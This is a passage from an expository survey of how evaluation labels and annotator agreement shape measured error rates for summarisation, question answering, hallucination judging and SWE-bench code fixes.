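The share of unfaithful sentences is 14% if Out-Dependent sentences count as faithful, 22% if they count as unfaithful, and about 15% (14/92) if they are left out. A yes-or-no evaluation of the same sentences could have produced any figure from 14% to 22%, depending on how each annotator treated outside knowledge, and readers could not have told which rule was used.

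The choice affects some models much more than others. The share of sentences labeled unfaithful ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's share was about 6%, less than half the average, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of sentences in the two uncertain classes, at 15%. Across the whole collection, nearly all sentences in those classes were Out-Dependent. If that is also true of GPT-5, its strict rate is about 20%, which is roughly average.

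A choice that moves the error rate for sentences by eight points can move the rate for whole summaries by about twice as much. Summaries in VeriGray average five sentences. If errors fell independently on 14% of sentences, 53% of summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.86⁵). At 22%, the share would be 71%. The true figures are probably lower, because weak models make many of the errors and these will cluster in the same summaries.

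The right figure depends on what the summary is for. The models were instructed to use only the passage, so an Out-Dependent sentence arguably breaks the instructions even when it is true. This matters in a legal or medical setting, where a reader may need to know exactly what a document says. But a reader who wants to understand a golf story will probably be glad to learn what the jacket stands for.

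### How detectors fare

Ding and colleagues also used VeriGray to test programs that detect unfaithful sentences. For the main comparison, they removed the uncertain classes and the sentences without facts. Recall and precision are defined as in grammar correction, but they count unfaithful sentences instead of edits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful sentences and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

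| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| MiniCheck | 61.8% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 86.8% |

Even with the difficult classes removed, the best detector missed three in ten unfaithful sentences, and about a third of the sentences it flagged were faithful. On FaithBench, no detector had exceeded 62% balanced accuracy, but those summaries were selected because detectors disagreed about them.

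The researchers then asked the language models to use the full set of labels. All of them had low recall for Out-Dependent sentences, which they mostly labelled as supported by the document. Ding and colleagues think the models may fail to separate their own knowledge from the document's content. If so, they make the same mistake as an annotator who follows golf and doesn't realise that the article never mentions winning.

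With access to web pages, GPT-5 was more precise when it used the Out-Dependent label, but it didn't find more of these sentences. This is disappointing because the task was easier than searching the open web would be. The pages came from the annotators' searches for Out-Dependent sentences, so the model didn't have to find them among millions of irrelevant ones. The existence of a matching page was also a hint that the sentence needed one.

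The finer labels were more useful at the other end of the scale. GPT-5 with web pages labeled over 60% of all sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A team could accept those sentences with little risk and have people check the rest.

### Does the new label settle disagreements?

VeriGray doesn't show whether its definitions make annotators agree more often. Ding and colleagues report no figure for agreement between their two annotators, and the second annotator reviewed labels the first had already chosen. Both annotators did have to pass a quiz, and the software rejected labels that didn't match the steps of the decision tree. Ding and colleagues then used five language models to check the labels, and the annotators reviewed every case in which a model's output conflicted with the label. But this last check left out sentences labelled Out-Dependent or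 Ambiguous, so it could catch sentences wrongly left out of these new classes but not sentences wrongly put in them.

The clearest view of the new boundaries comes from four sentences that Ding and colleagues relabelled to show errors in FaithBench:

| Source | Summary | FaithBench annotators | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Booker Prize is in its 46th year | This is the 2014 prize | All chose consistent | Out-Dependent |
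| A day's five holes-in-one levelled a record, and one golfer made two of them | His two holes-in-one tied the record | One of four chose benign and two questionable | Fabricated |
| A plant had "another explosion" in July 2013 | That was its last explosion | Two of three chose questionable | Out-Dependent |
| Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace" | The warnings were to leave Syrian airspace | All chose unwanted | Ambiguous |

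The definitions work well for the first two. Nobody can get from "46th year" to 2014 without knowing when the prize began, and the record for holes-in-one plainly belonged to the day and not to the golfer. The explosion is harder to label because an annotator could confirm that it was the last one only by showing that no other followed, and few web pages report that an event didn't happen.

The label for the jet is doubtful. Ding and colleagues argue that "its" is ambiguous, but when Turkey complains about a jet in "its airspace", "its" most naturally refers to Turkey. The FaithBench annotators, who unanimously called the summary wrong, seem to have the better case. A determined reader can find a second meaning in many sentences, and the definition doesn't specify how plausible that meaning must be.

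Annotators can disagree about where language ends and outside knowledge begins, just as they once disagreed over yes-or-no labels. One annotator might treat "Red Devils" as a word for Manchester United that any competent reader of football news should know, while another might treat the nickname as a fact about the club. A summary that swaps the names is Implicitly-Supported on the first view and Out-Dependent on the second.

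By a rough calculation, the new disputes could easily cancel the gain. Suppose that with two labels, annotators would split on half of the Out-Dependent sentences, or 4% of all sentences in VeriGray. A perfectly clear third label would remove those splits. But the third label has to be distinguished from both Implicitly-Supported and Fabricated, which together cover 24% of sentences. If annotators disagreed over whether it applied to one in six of these, they would create as many disputes as the label had removed. The new disputes might matter less, since the record would at least show that outside knowledge was the issue.

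### Claims that the source can't settle

With a simpler third label, annotators don't have to search for outside knowledge. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, evaluated texts that language models had written from structured data such as weather records and phone specifications. A claim was an Incorrect Fact if it contradicted the data, and Not Checkable if the data neither confirmed nor contradicted it. In one of their examples, the data give an actor's occupation and date of birth, and the text calls her "popular" and "Indian". Both words are Not Checkable, even though a quick search might confirm her nationality. The label therefore covers claims that Ding and colleagues would divide into Fabricated and Out-Dependent. Evaluations of question answering use a related label, "possibly correct", which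 the next section describes.

Three researchers independently marked the errors in 240 texts. There was also a label for claims that are misleading without being strictly false. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| What the annotators had to agree on | Incorrect Fact | Not Checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.370 | 0.399 | 0.020 |
| How many errors each text has | 0.549 | 0.530 | 0.033 |
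| The average number of errors per system | 0.810 | 0.498 | −0.072 |

In individual texts, annotators agreed about Not Checkable claims as well as they agreed about plain factual errors. This is the best evidence in these studies that a third label can be as reliable as the labels beside it. The definition probably helped, since annotators could check whether an entry was in the data. Agreement was no better than chance for Misleading, which requires annotators to imagine how a reader might be misled. Still, agreement on Not Checkable was only moderate, at 0.53, and no study here ran the direct test of giving the same texts to one group with two labels and another with three.

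The last row needs explaining because annotators usually agree more on averages over many texts than on single texts. That happened with Incorrect Fact but not with Not Checkable. Song and colleagues attribute the low figure to subjectivity. This could mean that some annotators were consistently stricter than others, since averaging removes random slips but not steady differences in strictness. Alternatively, the systems may have differed less in how many uncheckable claims they made, which would lower alpha just as rare errors lower kappa.

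Song and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mark the errors. Both had the same instructions and the same definitions. These are the total numbers of errors each marked in the 240 texts:

| Label | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect Fact | 284 | 371 |
| Not Checkable | 80 | 25 |
| Misleading | 35 | 95 |
| Other | 53 | 75 |

Gemini marked more errors than GPT-5.1 in every category except Not Checkable, where it marked less than a third as many. In the weather reports, GPT-5.1 labelled 20 claims uncheckable and seven misleading, while Gemini labelled one uncheckable and 57 misleading. The totals don't show how often the two models gave the same words different labels, but a difference this large suggests they separated uncheckable from misleading claims differently. A study that reported only the number of uncheckable claims would reach very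 different conclusions depending on which model did the labelling.

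## Question answering: answers that are right but not on the answer key

Annotators can check a summary against its source, but for a question such as "Who won the last season of Bake Off?" they often have only an answer key, a short list of reference answers. The usual test accepts an answer only if it matches an entry on the key exactly, apart from small differences such as capital letters. A correct answer that is worded differently therefore fails, just as a correct translation can. If people can read a question in two ways, two answers with different meanings can also both be right.

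### A middle label for unclear questions

EfficientQA, a 2020 competition for question-answering systems, used a third label for such cases. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, describe how it worked. The questions were real Google searches, and each had up to five reference answers from Wikipedia. After scoring the systems by exact matching, the organisers had three annotators rate each answer. The annotators worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. They then chose one of three labels:

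| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Definitely correct | Correct on a usual reading of the question |
| Possibly correct | Could be correct on some reading |
| Definitely incorrect | Not correct on any reading |

An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two annotators chose that label. It counted as possibly correct if at least two chose "definitely" or "possibly".

The middle label, "possibly correct", covered answers that change over time, among other things. The questions were more than a year old, so the answer to one about the last season of a television show could have changed. The organisers told annotators to assume that someone could have asked the question at any time since the web began, and to choose "possibly correct" if the answer might have been right at some point in that period.

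People accepted many more answers than exact matching did. These are the results for two of the largest systems and two that had to fit into about 500 megabytes. The last column also includes the definitely correct answers.

| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedQA (Microsoft) | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Hybrid (Facebook) | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
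| UCL and Facebook's small system | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| RDR (Naver) | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

The ranking changed within both pairs of systems. Naver's system was 1.4 points behind its rival by exact matching, but 2.8 points ahead when only definitely correct answers counted and 7.6 points ahead when possibly correct answers counted too. Counting the possibly correct answers adds 8 to 13 points to a system's score, so readers need to know whether an evaluation includes them.

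To see why correct answers were missing from the key, Min and colleagues examined 50 questions for each of the two favourable labels. These were the most common reasons:

| Reason | Example | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE" | 60% | 22% |
| Ambiguous name or event | The "gold woman" in a film could be the character or the actress | 20% | 20% |
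| Different level of detail | "in Pawtucket" and "Rhode Island" | 14% | 6% |
| Unclear what kind of answer the question wants | "When" could call for an episode title or a date | 0% | 20% |
| Answer depends on the date | The finalists in a yearly championship | 0% | 18% |

The middle label, "possibly correct", fits the cases in the last two rows, and annotators gave those cases no other label. But 22% of the "possibly correct" sample meant the same as the key and should have been labeled "definitely correct". Some annotators may have chosen the middle label because they were unsure of the facts rather than because the question was unclear.

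### How well annotators recognised ambiguity

Two annotators agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct (kappa 0.714), but only 76.7% of the time on whether it was at least possibly correct (kappa 0.534). The second distinction, which separates "possibly correct" from "definitely incorrect" answers, was less reliable, perhaps because a determined reader can find a second meaning in many questions.

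Agreement was lowest on whether the question was ambiguous, at 61.3% with a kappa of 0.226, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Min and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is intrinsically hard to notice; an annotator who immediately thinks of one meaning has no reason to look for another.

Annotators who all notice that a question is ambiguous may still disagree about which answers are correct. All three annotators recognised that "who has the most superbowl rings" could refer to a player, a team or anyone including coaches, but each gave the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers" a different one of the three possible labels. Two of them called "Tom Brady" definitely correct and nobody called it incorrect, although two coaches had more rings. The annotators seem to have judged what the person searching probably wanted, which the instructions couldn't settle.

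To check whether ambiguity affected the competition's results, the organisers rescored the systems on clearer questions. They kept the 51.5% of questions that none of the three annotators had called ambiguous and for which at least three of the five original reference annotators had given a short answer. On these, accepting "possibly correct" answers raised the score of Facebook's Hybrid system by only 3 points, compared with 12.5 on the full set. Annotators were therefore mostly using this middle label as intended.

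Min and colleagues report that the overall rankings did not change on the clearer questions, although their figures show that the systems in second and third place swapped. Those two were less than a point apart both times, so the broader conclusion holds. Annotators can disagree about many single answers without changing the order of systems whose scores are far apart.

### What 493 missing answers had in common

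In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) ran a larger check with newer systems but without a middle label. They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from the same family of Google searches. Two of the researchers, who had access to a search engine, judged each answer correct or incorrect without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was on the answer key.

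They accepted 493 answers that exact matching had rejected. These are the main reasons:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| The question has a list of answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong key | 14% | The key gave "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group instead of "Mestizos" |

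A longer key or a more flexible matching program could accept most answers in the first row. A question that asks for an example may have hundreds of correct answers, so its key will probably stay incomplete. If the key is wrong, a better matching program will only reject correct answers more consistently.

Exact matching lowered some systems' scores far more than others'. InstructGPT, an early chat-style language model, tended to reply in sentences, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the answer key listed only "1995". The researchers tested it once with the question alone and once after showing it 64 questions with short answers. They also used InstructGPT as an LLM judge, giving it the question, a reference answer and the answer to assess.

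| System | Exact match | People | InstructGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question alone | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| InstructGPT, after 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
| EMDR², a system that searches Wikipedia | 53.2% | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| DPR, an older search system | 45.9% | 58.8% | 55.1% |

The 64 examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its human score by only four, so most of the apparent improvement came from shorter answers. InstructGPT with examples ranked near the bottom by exact match but first by human judgement. Its lead over EMDR² was only about eight questions out of 301, too few to establish which was better.

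The judge corrected most of the key's omissions, rejecting only 149 of the 493 answers. But it too often accepted long answers that were wrong. The annotators rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave when shown only the question, and Kamalloo and colleagues found unsupported claims in 47 of these. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4 accepted nine. One such answer said in detail that Jack Nicholson had won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, when he won in 1976. A judge can easily accept a fluent answer with a plausible name and a wrong year, especially if it made the same mistake itself.

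The two annotators disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled these cases. Most involved ambiguous questions, questions with a list of answers, or answers that depend on the date. The researchers repeated the exercise on an older set of questions about news articles, after earlier researchers had removed ambiguous and outdated questions from the set. The two annotators disagreed on only 8.0% of those answers. The topics and systems also differed, but the lower rate fits the idea that unclear questions caused much of the disagreement.

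### An answer for every reading

A key can list the correct answer for each meaning of a question instead of using a middle label. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,800 questions containing a name that several things share. One asks which genres *Americano* and *Sleepless in Seattle* have in common. The answer is drama if the question means the 1916 film *The Americano*, and romantic comedy if it means the 2011 film *Americano*. A program generated the questions and answers from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, so it could run the same search for every film with the name. The collection also has 1,800 questions without an ambiguous name.

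Three people checked the answers to 90 questions of each kind. They judged about 91% correct in both groups, but agreed less on the ambiguous questions:

| | Answers judged correct | Kappa for correctness | Kappa for natural wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous questions | 91.6% | 0.774 | 0.669 |
| Ambiguous questions | 91.2% | 0.534 | 0.632 |

The share of correct answers is almost the same in both rows, so the difference in kappa doesn't come from the mix of labels. Agreement on whether the wording sounded natural barely changed, which suggests that the annotators weren't simply less careful with the ambiguous questions. But this is another case of high agreement with a much lower kappa. By a rough calculation, raw agreement was about 97% for unambiguous questions and 93% for ambiguous ones.

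The comparison isn't quite fair, because the annotators had a different task for each group. For unambiguous questions, they checked whether the answers were accurate and complete. For ambiguous ones, Ji and colleagues asked them to check only the things the name could refer to, because checking everything would have taken too much work. Agreement was still lower on this narrower task.

Listing every reading also changes what the test measures. GPT-5 found 71% of the listed answers to unambiguous questions and 48% of those to ambiguous ones, although over 90% of the answers it gave were correct in both cases. A model that picks the most likely film and answers correctly for it will score poorly. That scoring is reasonable if the user wants every possibility, but many people would prefer one good answer or a question about which film they mean. The key also covers only ambiguity from shared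 names, not questions whose answer depends on the date or on what the person wanted.

### When a model doesn't answer

Evaluators can also avoid ambiguity by asking only questions that have a single, indisputable answer. SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions, follows this rule. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, question writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

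Despite these precautions, an estimated 3% of questions still had problems. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the team examined the answers that differed from the key. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and reputable websites gave different dates.

SimpleQA also has three grades, but its third is "not attempted" rather than "possibly correct". An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference without contradicting it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference nor contradicts it, as when a model says "I don't know".

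"Not attempted" describes what the model did, whereas "possibly correct" usually reflects a problem with the question. For the question about Super Bowl rings, "I don't know" is not attempted, while "Pittsburgh Steelers" is an attempt that is correct on one reading of the question. If an evaluation put both in a single "unclear" category, nobody could tell whether a high figure came from models declining to answer or from badly worded questions.

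The grade is useful because a wrong answer is often worse than none. These are the results for two of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −7.2 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude if only correct answers count, but Claude scores higher if each wrong answer cancels a right one, because it declined to answer a third of the questions. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty for wrong answers to suit the use. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

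Researchers still use the three grades in 2026, but with different definitions. Suppose the reference is "October 23, 2018" and a model answers "2018". Under SimpleQA's published definition, this answer counts as "not attempted" because it is incomplete but doesn't contradict the reference. The judge in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, must grade incomplete answers as incorrect. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the judge must grade any attempt, even a random guess, as correct or incorrect. Models that often give partial answers will therefore seem more cautious under SimpleQA's definition and less accurate under the one in *Cortex*.

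### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Modern language models usually give more than the answer on the key. If someone asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the key is "Melbourne", a model may add that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This addition counts as a hallucination if the label measures faithfulness to the key, but not if it measures factual correctness.

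Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two criteria formally. Let a be the answer, R the set of references, and c a single claim in the answer. The symbols are the ones used for summaries, so R ⊨ c means that the references support c. A label of 1 means hallucination:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

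y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is specific enough to verify and false, and 0 otherwise

The difference is easiest to see with the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference "Paris":

| Kind of answer | Example | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing added | "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with a false detail | "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
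| Wrong | "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with a true detail | "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |

The criteria lead to different labels only in the last of these four cases. That case resembles the Out-Dependent label for summaries, but when the reference is one word, checking almost any added detail requires outside knowledge. If applied strictly, the formulas also lead to different labels for vague additions such as "Paris, a wonderful city", which the reference doesn't support and nobody can prove false.

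The second row shows another way SimpleQA's grades depend on the wording. By SimpleQA's published definition, "Paris, founded in 1887" is correct because it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. Under the instructions in *Cortex*, it would be incorrect because it adds a false claim.

Valjakka and colleagues put 300 questions to three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and collected 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, comparing its specific claims with the references and looking up any that the references didn't settle. Refusals such as "I am not sure" counted as free of hallucination, so a model that refused every question would have been labelled as never hallucinating.

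A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two annotators agreed on 271 of them (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). Agreement was lowest for questions based on common misconceptions (kappa 0.690). The researchers didn't settle the 29 disagreements and used the first annotator's labels as the gold labels throughout.

### Automatic labels compared with people's

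By the gold labels, 401 answers contained a hallucination and 499 did not. The researchers tested several ways of producing such labels automatically. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer and a reference share in the same order, and BERTScore compares the words by meaning. The third method, an entailment model, estimates whether one text follows from another. In this table, a false alarm is an answer that only the automatic method labelled a hallucination, and a miss is one that only the annotator did. The kappas are averages over the three models that answered the questions.

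| Method | Kappa | False alarms, out of 499 | Misses, out of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |

The entailment model checks whether the answer follows from the reference, which is the faithfulness criterion. It rejected nearly every answer because answers like "Melbourne is the capital of Victoria" don't follow from references like "Melbourne".

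ROUGE-L made the opposite error, but only because the researchers had chosen its cut-off to fit the human labels. The usual form of ROUGE-L gives a score of 2/(n + 1) to an n-word answer that contains a one-word reference. The full answer about the Yarra has 19 words, so it scores 0.10. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, so this answer would pass, but so would many false answers that share a few words with a longer reference. Earlier studies that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed had used cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.5, any answer of more than three words would count as a hallucination when the reference is one word.

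The team then tested seven language models as judges, each with two main sets of instructions. The faithfulness prompt told the judge to flag any claim that the reference didn't support and not to use outside knowledge. The factual prompt told it that missing from the reference is not the same as contradicted by it, and that additional correct details are not hallucinations. The arrows run from the faithfulness prompt to the factual one:

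| Judge | Kappa | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

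With the faithfulness prompt, every judge made more false alarms than misses. The factual prompt reduced false alarms for all seven, and average agreement rose. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 385 errors in 900 answers to 123. Llama-3-8B became too lenient and missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations. All seven judges had passed a test with six simple examples of the factual rule, so passing such a short test is poor evidence that a judge will apply a rule well to real answers.

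GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are both large, capable models, but with the faithfulness prompt they were at opposite extremes of agreement with the human labels. GPT-5.4's low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that it judged badly, since it was instructed to reject every unsupported claim and apparently did so. Claude agreed better with the human labels, perhaps because it applied the instructions less literally. Testing this would require human labels for faithfulness, which the study didn't collect. When an LLM judge is chosen by its agreement with people, a practice covered in a later section, that agreement is informative only if the people and the judge apply the same criterion.

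### Was it the criterion or the longer prompt?

The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual prompt and a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts:

| | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
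| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the longer ones. Adding the decision tree changed agreement little for the factual prompt and lowered it for the faithfulness prompt, probably because it made the judge apply the unwanted rule more thoroughly. Adding more rules for special cases did not consistently improve agreement.

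Another experiment tested whether the added details caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer. The model could only remove words, and people excluded two answers where the deletion had gone wrong. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the remaining 138 full answers as hallucinations (52.9%), but only 32 of the shortened versions (23.2%).

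This is strong evidence that extra material caused over half of the false alarms, because the core answers stayed the same. Some of that material was off topic, such as an opening explanation that the model was a neutral AI assistant without personal opinions. The 32 remaining false alarms must have other causes, which could include leftover details or answers that reword the reference.

The criterion also changes how the three answering models compare. These are the shares of their answers that each labeller called hallucinations:

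| Labeller | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness | 57% | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, factual | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 79% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 38% | 47% | 59% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. Mistral is 13 points worse than Gemma by the human labels. That gap grows to 32 points when GPT-5-mini judges the answers with the faithfulness prompt, probably in part because Mistral writes longer answers. GPT-5.4 with the same prompt flags almost every answer, which leaves only two points between Gemma and Llama. Someone who read only the headline figures could conclude that nearly all of Mistral's answers were false, although the annotator found a hallucination in about half.

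### Why long answers remain difficult

Changing the criterion didn't remove the effect of answer length. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Over a quarter of the 900 answers were cut off at the length limit, and the judges disagreed with the annotator on 20% to 23% of these.

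As with summaries, one false claim is enough to make the whole answer count as false, and longer answers usually contain more claims. Suppose a judge and an annotator agree on 98% of claims, and any disagreement about a claim leads them to label the answer differently. They would agree on 98% of answers with one claim but only about 82% of answers with ten (0.98¹⁰). In practice, some disagreements won't affect the label, because both have found another error in the same answer.

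People seem to cope with length better than GPT-5-mini does. The second annotator's kappa with the first was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on answers that stopped mid-text. GPT-5-mini's was 0.80 on complete answers but only 0.53 on the others.

Valjakka and colleagues conclude that automatic methods agree with a person substantially less than two people agree with each other. This is clearly true of the text-similarity scores, but less clear for the best judge. With the factual prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's labels differed from the first annotator's on 12.4% of the 900 answers, while the second annotator's differed from the first's on 9.7% of a smaller set. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be the annotator's oversights, but nobody rechecked those answers.

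## Software fixes: tests that reject working solutions

A program is also a text with many correct versions. Suppose a program that calculates averages crashes on an empty list. One developer checks the length of the list before dividing, another lets the division fail and catches the error, and a third moves the calculation into a new function. These fixes may share little code, but they are equally valid if they all return 0 for an empty list and the right average for any other. Developers can also choose names freely, so the number of valid fixes is practically unlimited.

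Unlike translations, code can be run, so evaluators can use tests, which are short programs that call the new code and check what it does. A test that checks whether an empty list gives 0 accepts all three fixes, and nobody has to list them in advance. In principle, this avoids the low coverage of reference translations and corrections. But developers usually write tests with one particular fix in mind, and the tests can depend on details of that fix.

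### How SWE-bench labels a fix

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, which is a fault report or feature request on GitHub. A developer then proposed a change to the code, known as a pull request or patch, and the project's maintainers merged it into the project. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the benchmark uses the tests from that pull request to label solutions. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check whether a fix works. Others pass both before and after, and check that a fix hasn't broken anything else.

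A model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its fix counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes.

The tests can depend on decisions that the issue doesn't mention. In one problem, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting, and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". They had settled on that wording in a discussion the model isn't given. A model would fail if it made the setting work, which is a sensible response to the complaint, or if it gave the same warning in other words.

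### Filtering the problems by hand

To remove such problems, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. The developers rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified each issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 on either scale marked the problem as unfit for use. The developers had to pass an entry test but didn't need experience with the projects.

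Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a problem. A majority vote would have kept problems with faults that only one developer noticed. The stricter rule makes sense when missed faults are the main risk, but it also discards sound problems when one developer is too critical.

For 38.3% of the problems, at least one developer objected to the description, and for 61.1%, at least one objected to the tests. Altogether, the screening removed 68.3% of the problems. These figures depend heavily on the rule that one objection was enough. If three people each flagged 32% of problems at random, 69% would be flagged at least once, so the total is weak evidence of how often the developers agreed. OpenAI released the individual ratings but gave no agreement figure in its announcement.

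About 540 problems passed the screening. OpenAI chose 500 of them for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the long ones as possible. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the old benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed many problems that were impossible rather than just hard.

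Some flawed problems remained. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Epoch AI had been confident that the rate was low because maintainers had merged every original fix and three people had checked every problem.

### Narrow and wide tests

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, but it had risen by only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected 138 problems that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. The percentages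 work out to these counts:

| Finding | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of one particular fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. One of Pylint's tools draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user's example declared that the variable "a" holds text, and the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

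The developer who fixed this issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the test file begins by importing it by name. Suppose a model puts the same logic into a function called `read_type_hint`, and the diagram now shows "a : String" as the user asked. The test file stops with an import error before it has checked any diagrams, so the model's fix gets the same label as no fix at all.

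A person reviewing the code would hardly care what the function was called, but the test accepts only one name. Running the code was supposed to avoid this reliance on a single accepted wording.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters. The reported fault is that it misses one of the solutions. The developer's pull request fixed this fault and two others, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

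### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, which it had chosen because a strong model kept failing them. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark.

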